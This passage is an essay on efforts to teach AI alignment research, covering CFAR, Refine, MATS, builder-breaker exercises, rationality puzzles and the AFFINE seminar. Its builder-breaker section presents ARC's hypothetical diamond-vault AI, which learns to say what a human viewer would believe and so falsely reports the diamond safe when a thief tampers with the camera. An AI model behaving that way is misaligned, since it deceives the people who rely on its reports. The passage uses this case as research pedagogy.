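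Salamon explains her new approach to teaching with an example from chess. People who play the moves that look good to them find out from their opponent what they overlooked, while people who play a friend's moves learn less from losing because they had no reasoning of their own to correct. She therefore wants guests to try a technique only if it makes sense to them, not because an instructor recommends it.

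The November guests' favorite activity was Questing, which took up three and a half hours of the last full day. One person works on whatever they like for about ten minutes while a partner helps as directed, and then they swap. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* includes a guest's account of Questing at the January 2026 workshop near Austin, Texas, despite the year in its title. The guest talked through some research problems with instructors and saved at least 20 hours of work, but thought similar advice was probably available elsewhere.

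*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* also describes the classes. An instructor typically spent 20 minutes giving examples to six to ten people, who then practised in pairs for 40 minutes. In one class, the attendee who wrote the account realized that they had been judging how happy other people were by imagining themselves in the same situation. They couldn't follow some of the more theoretical classes. They had flown in from Australia and weren't sure the trip had been worth the time.

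CFAR advertised its next workshop, from September 30 to October 4, 2026, as a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality. Kingsley and pregreene (2026), in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, announced another for March 2027 in the same format. So far the evidence that the new workshops work is that guests like them, which is the kind of evidence CFAR had in 2013. In *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, Salamon was still asking readers what data she should collect. None of this is much evidence about problem-finding, which the new workshops don't claim to teach.

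### Refine and the search for unusual minds

In 2022, the London alignment company Conjecture ran Refine, a three-month paid program for people who wanted to do conceptual alignment research. Researchers in this area try to work out what exactly the problem is and what kind of approach could solve it. The organizer, Adam Shimi, thought that existing programs mostly taught newcomers to continue an established researcher's work. He wanted people who would develop research agendas radically different from anything in the field. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* gives another reason for the program: newcomers who start on their own don't know any researchers and so get almost no feedback.

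In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored Refine zero out of five by the standard he had set himself. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

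He put this down partly to advertising on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, where he could not expect to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought each participant still needed to improve in at least one important respect, such as producing their own ideas or coping with the difficulties of independent research.

The teaching also suited the participants poorly. They had been chosen for thinking differently, but they spent much of the program discussing two of Shimi's own ideas and getting feedback on theirs. If he ran it again, he would start with a tour of existing research and have participants find as many flaws as possible in people's models of alignment, so that they practised criticizing existing approaches before trying to invent their own.

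Zero out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a very good program produced one original thinker for every ten participants, a group of five would still contain none

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. The participants also got something out of it. They published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and all five said that Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some of them had worked in alignment before they came.

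Shimi didn't run a second group. He had begun to doubt the goal of training new people in the hope that they would find the right direction, because it left the hardest question to somebody else. He preferred to work on that question himself and was glad to leave training researchers to MATS.

### MATS and apprenticeship

MATS, a research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. One member of the pilot remembers it as more open-ended than later rounds, which have been closer to apprenticeships. Applicants now choose among "streams", each led by one or more researchers with their own agenda, who select the applicants they want.

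The program usually lasts about twelve weeks, though the autumn 2026 round took ten. Twelve weeks give fellows 60 working days, whereas MIRI's summer fellows in 2016 had three days of joint research. Fellows can also apply to extend their research, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* says that about 80% of recent applicants were able to. MATS is therefore much closer to the long apprenticeships in which scientists seem to pass on research judgment, though it is still far shorter than a doctorate.

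MATS is also much larger than anything MIRI ran. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, and MATS made around 120 offers. It now runs three rounds a year. By its own figures, MATS has helped produce more than 215 publications in four years, and 75% of the people who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its h-index is 59, meaning that 59 of its publications have at least 59 citations each. About a tenth of alumni have helped found AI safety startups, including Apollo Research.

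These are impressive results, but a program that rejects 17 of every 18 applicants would probably have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about its influence, and 123 responded. MATS warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, so it treats the results as an upper limit on its impact. A closer analysis of 106 respondents from the more recent rounds implies that about 64% had published something since the program. The share was lower in the latest two rounds, whose members had had less time to publish.

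Alumni also said how MATS had helped them, most often by improving their research or technical skill (32 mentions). A stronger résumé got 30 mentions, professional connections 24, and a reference from a mentor 21. MATS concludes that alumni credit connections and credentials more often than skill, which is true of the last three answers combined. Still, many of the 32 who cited skill probably had become better researchers after twelve weeks of full-time research.

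The survey has no question about whether anyone noticed a serious problem that nobody had described. MATS understandably counts jobs and papers instead. Its stated purpose is to remove the shortage of trained people in AI alignment and security, so when an alumnus takes a job in the field, the program has done what it set out to do. Jobs and papers are also easy to count within a year or two. But a fellow usually begins with a question from the mentor's agenda, so a good paper is mainly evidence that the fellow can solve problems other people have posed.

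MATS does try to measure something closer to problem-finding, but only when people apply. Applicants for its empirical research track take a standardized test that includes "research taste", the ability to tell promising research from unpromising. If fellows took a second version at the end of the program, MATS could at least see whether their scores had gone up.

The scores might be hard to trust, though. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals written by an AI. After the researchers discussed their disagreements, Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons that people felt strongly about, and still estimated that a researcher would agree with the final answers 77% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Choosing the better of two proposals is also easier than finding the flaws in a single proposal that looks fine.

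Some mentors taught research skills as well as supervising projects. The best-known is John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher. His *Framing Practicum* posts, published on LessWrong in 2021, show the kind of exercise he favors. In each, he explains a general pattern, such as a stable equilibrium, and asks readers for three examples unlike any they have seen. Readers practice the limited kind of transfer that readers of the Outcome Pump needed, but the exercise wouldn't help them with a flaw that fits no pattern they know.

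Johannes C. Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research himself, praised Wentworth in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), a funding appeal for a new seminar. Mayer knew of nobody else who had thought seriously about the skills alignment researchers need and then tried to teach them to a fair number of people. He thought Wentworth got a lot right at MATS but taught only a fraction of what was necessary.

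### Building a plan and breaking it

The exercise that most directly trains people to find problems began as a research method. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, used it in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. A builder proposes a method for making an AI safe, and a breaker describes a case in which the method fails. The builder then revises the method, and the two repeat the process. The failure only has to be plausible, not likely, and the builder needs a method that works in every case the breaker can think of.

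The report's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI understands what is happening in the vault far better than its owners, who have only a camera image. The owners want to ask it whether the diamond is really there and get an honest answer.

The builder might suggest training the AI on questions that people can already answer and rewarding it when it is right. The breaker imagines an AI that has learned to say whatever a person watching the camera would say. It does just as well in training because the person is right in those cases. But when a thief fixes a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the AI reports that the diamond is safe.

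The builder next proposes that engineers stage thefts, including some that an ordinary viewer would miss, and reward the AI for reporting them. The breaker then imagines an AI that says what the best-informed engineer would say. It reports every trick that the engineers understand, but when a thief uses one that only the AI understands, it still says the diamond is safe. To go on, the builder has to find a form of training that rewards an AI for saying what it knows without equally rewarding it for imitating well-informed people, a difficulty that wasn't apparent from the first proposal.

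Each round takes a few minutes, and both players can see whether the case defeats the method, without waiting years for an experiment. Unlike Murphyjitsu, the exercise continues after the planner feels confident, because the breaker has no attachment to the plan and wins by finding another case that defeats it.

The exercise has limits. Two beginners may share a blind spot and agree that a bad plan is sound, or accept a clever argument that a more experienced person could answer immediately. The role also prompts the breaker to look for a flaw, but someone who has played it fifty times might start looking unprompted. Practicing this way seems at least as likely to build that habit as reading about security mindset.

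In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center also opened the builder's role to the public by offering prizes for new answers to the diamond problem. It received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32. Its researchers looked for cases where the proposals would fail, and it published the ones that defeated the common types. The contest let many newcomers see how experienced critics attack a plan like theirs, but those critics did most of the attacking.

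### Puzzles with checkable answers

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, complained that people who practise thinking rarely find out whether they are getting better. In August 2023 he proposed "feedbackloop-first rationality", in which a teacher first looks for a task where people quickly find out whether they were right, and only then for techniques that help with it.

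One of his exercises uses *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles by Lewis Carroll Epstein that need careful thought more than formulas. Participants work on a puzzle until they are 95% sure of the answer, then look it up and consider what would have got them there faster. Somebody who gets only 15 of 20 puzzles right has good evidence of being overconfident, because a person who was really right 95% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 400 sets of 20.

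Another exercise uses *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the rules are written on the board as words the player can push. Breaking up the sentence "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls. Arnold has participants plan the whole solution to a level before they make a move. When they carry out the plan, they soon discover any rule they had misunderstood or taken for granted. An alignment researcher also has to find unstated assumptions in a plan before anyone carries it out, so the game is a better model of the work than most puzzles.

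In September 2024 Arnold published *Skills from a Year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*. Some of its advice is ordinary, such as taking breaks, and some relates to finding problems, such as trying to have at least three hypotheses. If the engineer with the silent alarm log had to think of a third explanation, she might find the one she missed.

This is one person's report of his own progress, without a comparison group, and it does not settle whether the practice transfers. Trials of other reasoning courses found that people can apply a rule to new examples, but Arnold hopes for more than that. A puzzle has an answer, the player knows it does, and the designer has supplied everything needed to find it. Someone reading an alignment plan has none of these guarantees, and a person could become very good at *Baba Is You* without ever considering what a copied AI might hide.

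### A month without deliverables

AFFINE, a seminar held from April 28 to May 28, 2026, is probably the recent program that most openly tried to train people to find the right questions. Thirty participants spent the month at Hostačov, a country house in the Czech Republic. One of the organizers, Mateusz Bagiński, had worked on a research fellowship under Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the 2015 MIRI fellow who wrote about the dangers of deference.

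AFFINE's organizers think that most programs push newcomers towards the wrong problems. They argue that a fellow who has to produce something in a few months will sensibly adopt someone else's view of alignment and work on a question that is easy to state in its terms. They also argue that AI systems are becoming very good at well-specified problems, so people will be most useful for noticing problems that nobody has yet specified. AFFINE therefore did not ask participants for papers or results.

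Participants didn't believe this at first. They tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted and do well at it. Eventually the organizers told them outright that the program was for ambitious theoretical work on the whole problem, not for experiments or anything they could make real progress on in a month. The organizers reported that this helped, and that people began filling whiteboards instead of reading papers. But participants now also knew what kind of work the organizers admired, and some may have used that knowledge to keep trying to please them.

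AFFINE had mentors, including several established alignment theorists, but it relied mostly on participants teaching one another. Participants used an app to list the topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session with them. Explaining an argument to someone who keeps asking questions requires knowing why each step holds, so it is a good way to expose opinions that people have adopted from others without understanding the reasons. But it mainly develops an understanding of known arguments.

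Mayer had objected to this before the seminar began. He wrote that the organizers had no model of what makes someone good at alignment research, and that the proposal didn't try to describe the skills. In his experience as a teacher, the main difficulty was getting students to seriously attempt the hard problem. They drifted to an easier one, or read the Sequences or studied linear algebra instead, because a textbook always offers an obvious next step.

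Bagiński replied that the organizers knew about these difficulties and meant to teach the skills, mainly in a fellowship over the following 11 months. The first month was for understanding the problem, which would also show people which ideas predictably fail. He didn't expect most people to acquire the skills even by the end of the fellowship. A month after the seminar, the organizers were still planning the fellowship, so the training his answer relied on hadn't started. Mayer had joined the seminar as a mentor.

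Participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The organizers think they got people to think freely, but say they can't measure this. They don't report whether anyone found a new problem, though they had warned donors not to expect novel research within the month.

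They had hoped to start a second seminar as early as the end of 2026. They want to open it with the hard problems and the obvious gaps in existing models, leave more time for whiteboards, and add workshops on research skills. Their only example of such a skill is builder-breaker.
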